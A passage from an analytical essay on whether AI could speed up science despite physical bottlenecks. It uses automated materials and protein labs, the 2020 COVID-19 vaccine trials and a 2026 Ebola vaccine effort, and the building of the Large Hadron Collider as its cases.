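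People still chose the targets, refilled the powders, loaded vials and crucibles, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with breakdowns. Over a year and a half and 2,455 samples, Szymanski and colleagues recorded an average fault rate of 3.9%, mostly from mechanical problems such as an arm failing to pick something up. When a fault occurs, the affected task stops until a person steps in, while the other stations keep working. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes the same division of labour in other laboratories that run around the clock.

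### Six rounds at Ginkgo Bioworks

The best-documented case in biology connects GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to the robots of Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how Smith, Wong and colleagues used this system to look for a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in a liquid extract of broken-open bacteria instead of inside living ones.

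GPT-5 designed plates with 384 wells, each plate testing 78 mixtures in four copies alongside controls. A program rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. The robots filled each well with 20 microlitres and left the plates at 30 °C, usually for 20 hours. The test protein glows green, so an instrument could measure how much of it each well had produced. GPT-5 then received the data, wrote notes on the results and designed the next round.

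In six months the laboratory completed six rounds with 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures, or about 36,000 mixtures counting other plates. The cost of the protein fell to $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698, and the yield per litre rose by 27%. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design errors. In one, a mistake in converting units left only two sugars in the wells.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. The results jumped in the fourth round, when the staff had improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and GPT-5 had gained access to the internet, data-analysis tools and the paper that described the record recipe. But GPT-5 had proposed several of that recipe's key ingredients before seeing it. The best mixtures may also not suit other proteins. When the team tried one mixture on twelve others, only six came out in amounts large enough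 to see in a standard test. All the authors work or have worked for the two companies, which paid for the study.

Smith and colleagues describe the remaining human work as mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials. According to their list of who did what, eight people prepared batches of extract, five made stock solutions, eight loaded the robots and did manual experiments, and six monitored the equipment remotely. Some did more than one of these jobs, including the two who wrote the robot protocols.

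| | A-Lab | GPT-5 and Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 353 recipes | 29,527 mixtures |
| Elapsed time | 17 days | 6 months |
| Rounds | varied by compound, five for one difficult target | 6 |
| Main wait in each round | about 7 hours of heating, plus cooling | usually 20 hours of incubation |
| Published cost | none | $422 per gram of protein, no total for the project |
| Work left to people | choosing targets, refilling, cleaning, repairs | making extract and solutions, loading, writing protocols, monitoring |

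The materials were probably cheap. The 480 plates held less than four litres of liquid, which would have cost under $7,000 at the price of the earlier record recipe. That excludes plates, instruments and staff. In automated laboratories, reagents and consumables cost more than personnel, according to Smith and colleagues.

The six 20-hour incubations took five days in total, or about 3% of the six months. The rest went on handling plates, buying ingredients, improving the extract and other work that more staff and machines could speed up. If everything except the incubation had taken one day per round, the project would have finished in 11 days. OpenAI describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science, and in this case the reactions caused little of the delay between iterations.

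### A hundred times the equipment

Many experiments involve living cells, which need time to grow. The bacterium *E. coli* can double about every 20 minutes in rich medium at body temperature, while mammalian cells in a dish typically need about a day. Growing a single cell into a million takes 20 doublings, which is under seven hours for the bacterium and about 20 days for the mammalian cell.

Robots can sometimes shorten this wait by starting with more cells. Starting with a hundred instead of one saves 6.6 doublings, or nearly a week for mammalian cells. This does not work when all the cells must descend from a single cell, as when a biologist alters a gene and needs every cell in the population to carry the identical change.

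Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments at a time, and then expands to run 10,000. The table shows the most favourable case, in which the robots start each round as soon as the previous one ends.

| Experiment | Wait per round | Successive rounds per year | Experiments per year with 100 places | Experiments per year with 10,000 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria, 20 doublings | 6.7 hours | 1,300 | 130,000 | 13 million |
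| Cell-free protein synthesis | 20 hours | 440 | 44,000 | 4.4 million |
| Powders in a furnace, with cooling | about 1 day | 365 | 37,000 | 3.7 million |
| Mammalian cells, 20 doublings | 20 days | 18 | 1,800 | 180,000 |

The extra equipment multiplies throughput by a hundred but leaves latency and the number of successive rounds unchanged. A five-round search with mammalian cells takes a hundred days in either laboratory. The larger laboratory gains more from each round, but only about 1.5 times as much if variant quality is normally distributed.

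Extra equipment can cut the number of rounds if researchers know all the options in advance. One of the A-Lab's difficult targets was a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen. The first four recipes, at 1,100 °C, gave glassy samples containing little of it. At 800 °C, all four ended in the same two intermediates, which have little tendency to react further. The algorithm then proposed two new recipes. One of them gave a more reactive intermediate at 900 °C, and at 1,000 °C the same recipe gave a 75% yield of the target. The search took 13 experiments in five rounds.

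The seven ingredients in these recipes can form 12 combinations, which makes 48 experiments at four temperatures. Eight furnaces could have run them all at once and found the answer in one round, avoiding four rounds of waiting. The algorithm instead avoided 35 experiments by computing between rounds.

### Smaller wells and no living cells

Cell-free methods shorten some waits by taking cell growth out of each experimental round. To test a new piece of DNA in living bacteria, a biologist has to put it into the cells, let them grow into colonies overnight and then grow a larger culture. Ginkgo's staff made their reference protein this way, and the final culture alone grew for 24 hours before they broke open the cells and purified the protein. For the cell-free experiments, they grew the bacteria in large batches beforehand and froze the extract. The bacteria still take as long to grow, but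 one batch supplies many plates and nobody has to wait for it during a round.

Small volumes mainly raise throughput, because a laboratory can fit more tests on a plate and spend less on each. They don't make the proteins form faster, though better equipment may shorten the reaction. Some of Ginkgo's plates spent six hours in a shaking incubator and others stood still for 20 hours, depending on which machine was free. Plates sometimes stood for up to 30 hours because the laboratory was busy.

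A smaller test may give a different result. The reaction depends on oxygen, and less of it gets into the liquid in a small well than in a tube. The recipe with the lowest cost in tubes produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre there but only 0.29 in the small wells, the lowest small-well yield among the six best recipes. A laboratory relying only on the small wells could have discarded it. Ginkgo's staff therefore retested promising mixtures in larger wells by robot and in tubes by hand. Researchers also can't use cell-free methods to answer questions about living cells, such as whether a drug kills a tumour cell and spares its neighbours.

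### Does money follow the thinking?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that shortages of this kind will not hold research back for long. It accepts that equipment, physical labour and experiments that must run in sequence will slow progress, but still considers a century's worth of progress in under a decade more likely than not. One reason is that fast fields such as mathematics can make up for slow ones. Another is that, with abundant AI thinking, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of research work on designing the best possible experiments and analysing the results. AI could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Because extra experiments would be so valuable, there would be strong incentives to pay for more of them. People would run them at first, under the direction of AI, and robots would take over later.

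To allow for all these obstacles, the paper assumes that ten times as much thinking is needed. That works only if there is no ceiling. Otherwise the conclusion depends on how quickly experiments increase. A footnote uses a harsher assumption, that additional researchers gradually run out of work that can be done in parallel. Multiplying research effort by ten million then makes technology improve about 13 times as fast, or less if ideas get harder to find.

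The A-Lab's results give a rough idea of how much a laboratory might gain from choosing experiments better. It ran 353 experiments on 57 target compounds, and each compound needs at least one, so perfect choice of recipes would have made the same equipment about six times as productive. To work ten times as fast, such a laboratory would also need 1.7 times as much equipment, or five times as much if better thinking could only double its output. If equipment grew 30% a year, it would increase 1.7-fold in two years and fivefold in a little over six. That seems compatible with a large acceleration within a decade, although a hundredfold increase in equipment would take more than 17 years.

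The A-Lab is good evidence that old data are useful, since 30 of the 36 compounds it made came from recipes that programs had derived from published work. But *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) points out that papers often leave out critical details of how a material was made, and that sometimes nobody knows which details matter. AI can't recover a detail, such as a heating rate, that the chemist never wrote down. In earlier work by the same team, the key to finding new superconductors was experimental data that the team had collected in a uniform way.

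The evidence on investment is less encouraging. If abundant ideas reliably attracted money for experiments, this should already be visible in materials science, where computers have made predictions plentiful. Yet predictions now outpace synthesis by orders of magnitude, according to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery*, and automation has not considerably changed the overall rate at which researchers make and discover materials. The investment argument could still hold, because many predicted materials may not be worth making and some predictions are wrong, as the A-Lab team found for a few of its targets. Funders may respond more strongly once AI can identify which candidates would be valuable.

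It is hard to say how quickly laboratories can expand. Jones notes that research on innovation has paid less attention to equipment than to people, so economists have few estimates. The A-Lab and Ginkgo's laboratory suggest that the speed depends on the design. The A-Lab has specially made grippers, furnace doors and mixing equipment, so much of a second one would have to be built to order. Ginkgo put each instrument on a cart with a standard robotic arm and a track for moving samples, so it can expand by adding more carts.

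Materials can also run short. GPT-5 suggested enzymes that might have made the reaction cheaper, but Ginkgo could not buy most of them and left them out. Existing equipment often stands idle. The A-Lab's 2,455 samples in a year and a half average 4.5 a day, about a fifth of the rate during the 17-day campaign. For a laboratory like that, the first step would be to use its machines more, which requires staff and worthwhile targets but no construction.

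Staff may be the slowest input to expand, because robotic laboratories need people who understand both the machines and the chemistry, and training them takes longer than installing a furnace. An A-Lab a hundred times as large would process about 2,100 samples a day, and at the same fault rate people would have to deal with at least 80 stoppages daily. The fault rate has fallen as the team has learned what goes wrong, and better robots should lower it further, reducing the need for these staff.

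## The COVID-19 vaccine trials of 2020

More robots would do little to speed up the last stage of vaccine development, in which researchers inject thousands of people and wait to see who falls ill. In 2020 governments and companies spent heavily to get through that stage quickly, and the first COVID-19 vaccines were ready in under a year. The timeline of their development shows which delays money could shorten.

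The American company Moderna makes vaccines from messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Its COVID-19 vaccine instructs the body's cells to make the spike protein on the virus's surface, so that the immune system learns to recognise the virus. The table's early dates come from Moderna and the later ones from *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds the development of vaccines against epidemic diseases.

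| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese authorities share the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists finish the design | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna completes the first batch for trials | 27 |
| 24 February | The batch passes its tests and leaves the factory | 44 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer gets an injection | 65 |
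| 27 July | The large efficacy trial begins | 198 |
| 18 December | US regulators authorise emergency use | 342 |

The design took two of the 342 days, so an AI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved at most two days. Scientists had done most of the thinking before the pandemic. They had learned from work on two related coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, how to hold the spike protein in the shape that provokes a strong immune response. In 2016 the US government had also awarded Moderna up to $125 million for an mRNA vaccine against Zika. Thinking could matter far more with a less familiar virus. Researchers have looked for an HIV vaccine for about forty years without success, and CEPI warns that the next pandemic virus may also be a hard target.

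Vaccine developers usually run separate trials in sequence, testing basic safety in phase 1, immune response in phase 2, and whether the vaccine prevents disease in a large group in phase 3. CEPI compared the first COVID-19 vaccines with earlier ones against shingles, human papillomavirus, pneumococcal infections and Ebola, and found that the COVID-19 vaccines took a fifth to a tenth of the time. In 2020, phase 3 took about four months instead of the usual 26 to 48, and regulators reviewed the results in less than a month instead of the usual year.

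### What the money bought

A company normally finishes one trial phase, studies the results and then decides whether to pay for the next. This saves money when a vaccine fails, but it leaves long gaps between phases. CEPI estimates that handovers and waits for decisions take up about twelve months of a usual programme, and that the COVID-19 developers cut them to less than three weeks. Pfizer and BioNTech tested several candidates at once and merged phases 2 and 3 into one trial, which began 13 weeks after they injected their first volunteer. Moderna ran its phases as separate trials and took 19 weeks to reach phase 3.

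The phases could not overlap completely. According to slides by Moderna (2020), phase 3 could start only once the company had animal data, a safety report from phase 2, and antibody and safety results from phase 1 volunteers who had received both doses. The phase 1 results also determined the phase 3 dose.

Money also paid for more volunteers. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled 43,548 people at 152 sites, and Moderna enrolled 30,420 at 99, according to *From Bench to the Clinic*. *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* reports that Pfizer raised its target from 30,000 to 44,000 during the trial. Pfizer filled the first 30,000 places in 54 days, with the help of a contractor that already ran trial sites around the world.

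Companies also began manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. AstraZeneca signed production agreements in April 2020 and started making doses on a commercial scale that summer, while phase 2 was still running. Moderna planned to go from 10 factory shifts a week to 21 by running three shifts a day, seven days a week. Making doses early meant they were ready when regulators gave permission, though it did not shorten any trial. If a trial had failed, that vaccine's doses would have been worthless.

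Some of the time saved came from faster analysis, the part of a trial that AI can help with most directly. Preparing trial data for analysis normally takes three to six weeks after the last entry. Pfizer did it in 22 hours with AI software that cleaned the data as they came in. A company with abundant AI could probably do this routinely, but in a four-month trial faster analysis can save little more than a few weeks.

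### What the money did not shorten

Vaccines take time to protect people, and more spending cannot make a volunteer's immune system respond sooner. In the Pfizer trial, according to *COVID‐19*, the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups had the same number of cases until about day 10, and the vaccine gave about 50% protection two weeks after the first dose.

Both vaccines needed two doses, 21 days apart for Pfizer and 28 for Moderna. To give the second dose time to work, Pfizer counted only cases that began at least seven days after it, and Moderna waited 14 days. Pfizer's main result therefore excluded illnesses in the first 28 days after joining, and Moderna's excluded those in the first 42.

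In October 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked companies to follow at least half of their phase 3 volunteers for two months after the last dose before applying for emergency use. Both trials met this condition, with a median follow-up of about two months, according to *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*.

| Wait | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna | What set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two doses | 21 days | 28 days | Nature, within a range that left the companies some choice |
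| From the second dose until cases counted | 7 days | 14 days | Nature, with a margin that the companies chose |
| Safety follow-up after the second dose | about 2 months | about 2 months | An FDA rule |

Delays set by biology and by rules are hard to separate completely. The second dose must come some weeks after the first to strengthen the response, but two companies with very similar vaccines chose gaps that differed by a week. The FDA asked for two months of follow-up and could have asked for one or six, but its choice also reflected biology, since most of the harms that vaccines cause have appeared within weeks of injection.

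The main results of the Pfizer trial cover the 110 days from 27 July to 14 November, according to *RNA-Based COVID-19 vaccine candidates with clinical phase trials in progress*. If the typical volunteer had two months of follow-up by the end, that person joined around 25 August and got the second dose in mid-September. On that assumption, enrolling the first half of the volunteers took about 29 days, the gap between doses 21 and the follow-up 60. More clinics and staff could have shortened only the enrollment period.

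The follow-up rule delayed Pfizer's application a little. The company announced its first positive result in early November and applied in the United States less than two weeks later, once it had the safety data. The requirement to show that vaccinated people fell ill less often caused a much longer delay. China and Russia approved vaccines without this evidence, relying on safety data and immune responses, and required phase 3 trials afterwards. China approved a vaccine by Sinopharm for emergency use on 22 July, a week after its phase 3 trial began and 133 days before Britain became the first country to authorise Pfizer's.

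CEPI finds no evident harm from these early approvals. This is some evidence that the rule could be looser in an emergency, but it isn't strong, because a harmless vaccine can still protect poorly. The World Health Organization (WHO) did not list Sinopharm's vaccine for emergency use until May 2021.

A single-dose vaccine avoids the gap between doses, but that does not by itself make a trial quick. Johnson & Johnson's single-dose vaccine took 173 days from the start of phase 3 to US authorisation, while Moderna's two-dose vaccine took 144.

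### How a trial counts towards its end

A phase 3 vaccine trial runs until a certain number of volunteers have caught the disease. Half the volunteers receive the vaccine and half a placebo, and nobody knows who got which. If the vaccine does nothing, the cases should divide about evenly between the groups. In the Pfizer trial, 8 of 17,411 vaccinated people and 162 of 17,511 in the placebo group fell ill, according to *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials*. The vaccinated group had 95% fewer cases. In Moderna's trial the numbers were 11 and 185, a reduction of 94%.

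The precision of the result depends on the number of cases, and more volunteers help mostly by producing more cases. With Pfizer's 170 cases, the uncertainty interval for the vaccine's efficacy ran from 90.3% to 97.6%. If the trial had stopped at about a quarter as many cases, with 2 in the vaccine group and 40 in the placebo group, the interval's lower end would have been about 81%.

The wait for those cases is roughly

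waiting time = cases needed / (volunteers × infection rate)

where the infection rate is the share of all volunteers, vaccinated or not, who fall ill each week. About 35,000 people counted towards Pfizer's main result, and the typical one was under observation for about seven and a half weeks after the counting began. With 170 cases, that gives a rate of about 0.065% a week, or one volunteer in 1,500.

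The table applies this rate to trials of different sizes. It assumes that every volunteer gets the first dose on the same day, that cases count from day 28 and that the FDA's two-month rule applies.

| Volunteers | Weeks of counting to reach 170 cases | Weeks from first dose to the 170th case | Weeks until the safety data are also complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 75 | 79 | 79 |
| 17,500 | 15 | 19 | 19 |
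| 35,000 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 12 |
| 70,000 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 12 |
| 350,000 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 12 |

With ten times as many volunteers, a trial takes twelve weeks instead of a year and a half. Another tenfold increase saves no time under the two-month rule. Without the rule, it would save seven weeks, but the trial would still take more than four weeks because volunteers need two doses and time to respond to them. The row for 35,000 volunteers matches the real trial only because the infection rate comes from that trial.

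Extra volunteers also make rare side effects easier to detect. A side effect that strikes one person in 10,000 would probably have affected about two of the 21,720 people who got Pfizer's vaccine. In a trial ten times as large, it would have affected about 22, which researchers would be much more likely to notice. But adding volunteers doesn't shorten the wait for a side effect that takes six months to appear.

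A higher infection rate shortens a trial, as extra volunteers do. At Pfizer's rate, Moderna's 30,420 volunteers would have needed about ten weeks to produce 196 cases. They took about six and a half, which implies a rate about one and a half times Pfizer's. Moderna recruited only in the United States, where infections rose steeply that autumn. Companies can also look for places where the disease is spreading. AstraZeneca used forecasts of where the epidemic would go next to run late-stage trials in Brazil and South Africa when cases were low in the northern hemisphere. Better forecasting is one way AI could shorten this part of a trial without more volunteers.

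### Infecting volunteers on purpose

Researchers can avoid waiting for infections by deliberately exposing volunteers to the virus in a *human challenge study*. The British government commissioned a group to develop one for COVID-19 in early 2020, according to *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*. Between March and July 2021, the researchers put a small amount of the original virus into the noses of 36 healthy people aged 18 to 30, who then spent at least 14 days in quarantine. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* describes the procedure and the year of check-ups that followed.

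In principle, challenge studies need very few people. *Human SARS-CoV-2 challenge uncovers local and systemic response dynamics* reports that six of the 16 volunteers whose cells the researchers examined in detail developed a sustained infection. At that rate, about 19 of the 50 unvaccinated people in a 100-person vaccine trial would be infected within two weeks. A trial that relied on natural infection would need about 15,000 people to get 19 cases in two weeks, at the rate in Pfizer's placebo group. This comparison favors the challenge study, because it counts infections whereas Pfizer counted illnesses.

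A challenge study has to wait for the vaccine to take effect, which for Pfizer's two doses means 28 days before anyone can be exposed to the virus. It also cannot replace safety data from tens of thousands of people. If regulators want two months of follow-up in a large group, a challenge study shows sooner whether the vaccine protects people but does not speed up authorisation.

The British study came too late to help with the first vaccines. It infected its first volunteer on 6 March 2021, three months after Britain had authorised Pfizer's vaccine. Researchers had to prepare the virus and a secure unit and settle on a dose, and this first study was meant to find out whether the method worked at all. CEPI concludes that such methods would have to be developed much faster to help in a pandemic. This is a construction delay, like the one described earlier for equipment, and researchers could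 do most of the work before an outbreak only if they already had the virus.

The ethical difficulty is greatest when the time saved would be most valuable. Early in a pandemic, nobody knows how dangerous the disease is to young adults, and there may be no treatment if a volunteer becomes seriously ill. The British team screened out people with known risk factors, used the lowest dose that laboratories could measure and gave six of the first volunteers an antiviral drug in advance. Chiu and Hampshire (2025), in *Response to comment about article ‘changes in memory and cognition’*, defend the study against ethical criticism by citing WHO's guidelines and wide public consultation beforehand. None of the 16 volunteers in the detailed group had a serious adverse event. But the study of memory and cognition found that infected volunteers did slightly worse on mental tests than uninfected ones for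 up to a year, although none of them reported lasting problems. Nobody knew about that risk in 2020, so volunteers could not have consented to it.

The results also apply to a narrow group. A study of healthy 20-year-olds cannot show whether a vaccine keeps 80-year-olds out of hospital, which was the main reason for wanting one. According to *Human challenge models for vaccine development*, some volunteers had only a passing infection, with virus detectable on scattered days and no antibodies afterwards, which makes it less clear what should count as a case. The method can also stop working as people become immune. In *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection* (Jackson, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), even 10,000 times the original dose did not produce a sustained infection in volunteers who already had antibodies.

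### The plan for 100 days

In 2021 the British government launched the *100 Days Mission*, which aims to have a vaccine ready for first use and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a virus that could cause a pandemic. The G7 and G20 have endorsed it. According to CEPI's *What will it take?*, a COVID-19 vaccine on that schedule would have arrived in April 2020, when the world had recorded about 2 million cases, instead of December, when it had recorded almost 70 million. *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (Rodriguez-Rincon, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites modelling in which a vaccine on that schedule would have prevented more than 8.3 million deaths.

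CEPI first worked out how fast developers could go if they combined the best practices of every company in 2020, and then what else would have to change for them to go faster.

| Stage | COVID-19 vaccines | Best practice combined | 100-day plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a vaccine ready for trials in people | 9 to 14 weeks | 5 to 7 weeks | about 30 days |
| Early trials | 13 to 19 weeks | 13 to 15 weeks | about 60 days for all the evidence before first use |
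| Phase 3 | 16 weeks on average | 15 weeks | continues after first use |
| Application and review | 5 weeks on average | 3 weeks | about 10 days |

Best practice brings the total down to 250 to 300 days. It shortens phase 3 by only one week, because the fastest companies had already saved nearly all the time they could by adding volunteers and sites.

The 100-day plan saves the rest of the time mainly by moving work to before the outbreak or after the first authorisation. Fewer than 30 families of viruses are known to cause disease in people. Developers would make and test a prototype vaccine for each of the most dangerous families in advance, then adapt the nearest one when a new virus appeared, which could take as little as two days. Regulators would authorise the vaccine for the people at highest risk based on the immune response it produced (a surrogate endpoint), and trials would keep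 counting infections while those people were being vaccinated. Somebody has to pay for all the prototypes, including the majority that will be for viruses that never cause a pandemic.

That leaves 60 days for testing in people, which is tight because a full immune response takes 14 to 21 days to develop. CEPI's figure of eight weeks is for a single-dose vaccine in favourable conditions, and a 28-day gap between doses would take up half of that time. CEPI hopes to find signs in the blood that predict protection earlier. It suggests that computer models could help, though it says that gaps in the understanding of immunology limit them more than computing does. Two months of follow-up after a second dose would not fit into 60 days, so the plan depends on regulators accepting a shorter follow-up, on the grounds that they already know how safe the underlying technology is.

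Its first real test came in 2026, with an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The Bundibugyo virus caused the outbreak, and it had no vaccine because researchers had concentrated on the more common Zaire species. CEPI issued its first development contracts within two weeks, and the first volunteers received experimental vaccines 80 days after the first reported case (Lurie and Kelland, 2026, *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*). By the hundredth day of the emergency, the DRC had more than 5,515 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths (Cullinan, 2026, *Ebola At 100 Days*), and there was still no proven vaccine.

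The trial to test whether any vaccine prevents Bundibugyo virus disease began on 26 October, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). It started with Ervebo, an existing vaccine against the Zaire species. The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo, from the University of Oxford, joined on 30 November. By then the DRC had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). The Oxford vaccine took about four months to get from its first volunteer to an efficacy trial, almost the same as Moderna's in 2020.

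Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues blame such delays largely on organisation. They find that health services and armed forces already have many of the capabilities the mission needs, but governments have not funded or connected them well enough to work quickly in an emergency. IPPS, the secretariat that monitors the mission, had warned in January, before the outbreak, that readiness was becoming more fragile (*Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*, 2026). Money and planning could therefore still save a good deal of time before a trial begins.

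Once the trial is under way, its speed again depends on the number of cases. Ebola is much rarer than COVID-19 was, so a trial among randomly chosen residents would need an enormous number of participants. The researchers instead use *ring vaccination*, which Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026) describes, and offer vaccines to contacts of confirmed patients. Contacts have a far higher infection rate, so the trial needs fewer of them. However, some may already be infected when they are vaccinated and fall ill before any vaccine could work. If other measures bring the outbreak under control, the infection rate will fall and the trial will take longer to produce a result. Gavi's *The world’s first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* (2026) reports that the Serum Institute of India had made about 620,000 doses of the Oxford vaccine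 by July, when the first safety trial was still recruiting its 50 volunteers.

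## Particle colliders

A vaccine developer with enough money can enroll thousands of volunteers within weeks, but physicists who need a new kind of data may have to wait decades for the machine that produces it. Amodei includes the shortage of data for choosing between theories in particle physics in his list of limiting factors. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

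A collider accelerates particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together inside detectors. Theorists proposed the mechanism behind the Higgs boson in the 1960s, and physicists announced the particle's discovery nearly half a century later. They found it with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border that belongs to CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics.

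### From approval to discovery

The dates below come mostly from CERN's *Switching on the Large Hadron Collider* and from *The Large Hadron Collider* by Lyn Evans (2011), who led the project.

| Date | Event | Years since approval |
|---|---|---|
| March 1984 | First workshop on the project | −10.8 |
| 16 December 1994 | CERN's Council approves the LHC in two stages | 0 |
| December 1996 | The Council approves building it in one stage | 2.0 |
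| 1998 | Digging starts | about 3.5 |
| June 2003 | Installation of the cooling line starts | 8.5 |
| 26 April 2007 | Crews lower the last magnet | 12.4 |
| 10 September 2008 | First beam | 13.7 |
| 30 March 2010 | Research programme starts | 15.3 |
| 4 July 2012 | Physicists announce the Higgs boson | 17.6 |

A funding dispute delayed the Large Hadron Collider before construction began. In December 1993 CERN's management proposed to build it within ten years. The following June seventeen member states voted for the proposal, but Germany and the United Kingdom blocked it under a new voting rule that gave large contributors more weight. They wanted the host countries, France and Switzerland, to pay more. The plan approved in December 1994 avoided a budget increase by leaving out a third of the main magnets at first. Two years later, contributions from Japan, India, Russia and Canada, together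 with loans, let the Council decide to install all the magnets from the start.

Maiani (2014), CERN's director-general at the time, recalls that bids for the 1,232 main magnets came in during the summer of 2001. By then Germany had announced a cut in its payments and other members wanted to cut theirs too, so CERN had no reserve for surprises. The cost estimate rose by 18%. CERN Courier considered this normal for such a complex project, since CERN's previous collider had overrun by a similar percentage.

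CERN already had the main tunnel, which was dug for its previous collider, the Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP). Digging began in 1983, according to the Institution of Civil Engineers' *Civil engineering at CERN*. The LHC also needed new caverns for its detectors and about 7 kilometres of connecting tunnels, which took until 2003. Crews could start on these while LEP was running, but they could not work in the ring itself until LEP closed in November 2000, so the LHC would have had to wait even if governments had agreed to pay in 1993. Many physicists were reluctant to close LEP, because its data had just shown hints of a Higgs boson at a mass of 115 GeV. Experiments at the LHC later found it at 125 GeV, beyond LEP's reach.

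In 2000 CERN expected to start the LHC in 2005, according to *Tunnels and Tunnelling*. By January 2004 the expected start was spring 2007. *The challenge of the LHC* (Evans, 2004) attributes that date to the supply of superconducting cable. CERN had to provide the cable to the magnet makers and could not risk letting them start until it was sure of a steady supply. Four suppliers also went bankrupt during the project, and CERN filled warehouses with magnet parts so that production could continue.

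Problems with the cooling line, which carries the liquid helium that keeps the magnets at −271 °C, then delayed installation. The single contractor for the whole ring ran into serious technical problems and stopped work in July 2004. A CERN team repaired the faulty sections, and the work resumed in November and ended in December 2006. Meanwhile, hundreds of magnets sat in car parks. Bernardini (2019), in *Technical coordination of Machines at CERN*, attributes five months of slippage to the cooling line, four to the connections between magnets, and seven to further faults in the connections and in the magnets that focus the beams before they collide. The total of 16 months is about the gap between spring 2007 and the first beam in September 2008.

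Nine days after the first beam, one of the 10,000 high-current joints between the magnets failed during a test. The escaping helium knocked about 50 magnets out of line. Crews removed 53 magnets and lowered the last replacement on 30 April 2009. The machine ran again that November. Evans recalls that engineers had estimated a one in 10,000 risk of failure for each joint. With 10,000 joints, that means one expected failure and a 63% chance of at least one.

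### Which steps could have overlapped

| Step | What held it up | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Disagreement between governments over who pays | A political deal |
| Access to the ring | LEP, in use until November 2000 | Closing LEP earlier, or a second tunnel |
| Magnets | Cable supply | More cable factories, ordered earlier |
| Cooling line | Faulty work by the only contractor | A second contractor |
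| Lowering the magnets | One shaft for 95% of them | A second large shaft |
| Connecting and testing | Faults that appeared on cooling or warming | Better checks and an early trial section |
| Repair | One bad joint | Better joints, or a way to find bad ones |

CERN already overlapped much of the work on the Large Hadron Collider. It developed the magnets during construction and treated the ring's eight sectors as separate machines, with crews doing different jobs in different sectors at the same time. A second shaft would have shortened the journeys made by the vehicles that carried the 34-tonne magnets. They travelled at no more than 3 kilometres an hour, so reaching the far side of the ring, 13.5 kilometres from any one shaft, took at least four and a half hours.

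Adding crews would have sped up the work less than proportionally. The crews connecting the magnets reached full speed only in the third sector, and those installing the cooling and ventilation only in the fourth. Eight sets of crews starting together would all have been slow at first, and any design mistake would have been repeated in eight places. This is an example of what Dierickx and Cool call time compression diseconomies, the extra cost of hurrying.

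Some faults also take time to appear. In September 2007, when engineers warmed up the first sector they had cooled, some of the flexible connectors in the beam pipe broke. To find and fix such a fault, a crew has to cool kilometres of magnets, warm them, repair them and cool them again. Warming is slow even with large heaters. CERN was still gradually raising the ring's temperature five weeks after it began warming the ring this summer, according to CERN's *The road to HiLumi* (2026).

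Without the 16 months of installation problems and the year and a half between first beam and research, the LHC would have begun research about twelve and a half years after approval instead of fifteen. The rest of the time was spent on digging, manufacturing and assembly, which AI could speed up only through better factories and robots. AI could help sooner by checking the design. Bernardini reports that the three-dimensional model of the tunnel was incomplete when cabling started, that nobody had checked the drawings for the cooling pipes against it, and that about 500 pieces of equipment ended up out of place. Catching such clashes is desk work and might have saved some months, though it would not have sped up cable production.

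AI's best-documented contribution to collider physics so far is in data analysis. In an interview reposted by Slashdot in February 2025, Mark Thomson, now CERN's director-general, compared collision data to protein folding, a problem that AI largely solved, and said AI had given fresh impetus to the search for new physics. According to CERN, the EU-funded iRIS project aims to use AI to make research facilities more sustainable, which is a different goal from building them sooner.

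### Data after construction

A finished collider keeps producing data for decades. Most processes that physicists study with it are rare and random, so physicists learn about them by counting events. If they expect N events, the actual count typically differs from N by about √N. The relative statistical error is therefore 1/√N, so quadrupling the data halves it. The error is 10% for 100 events, 5% for 400 and 1% for 10,000.

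At a steady collision rate, precision grows with the square root of time, like knowledge in the earlier table when φ is −1. After one year of running, physicists need three more years to halve the error, and after ten years they need thirty more. A second identical collider would double the data but cut the error by only 29%.

In 2010, CERN set up a project to raise the Large Hadron Collider's *luminosity*, which is proportional to the number of collisions per second. *High Luminosity Large Hadron Collider HL-LHC* (2017) warned that, without an upgrade, halving the error in the collider's measurements after 2020 would take more than ten years. The project's budget is about $1.5 billion, according to Zerlauth (2025).

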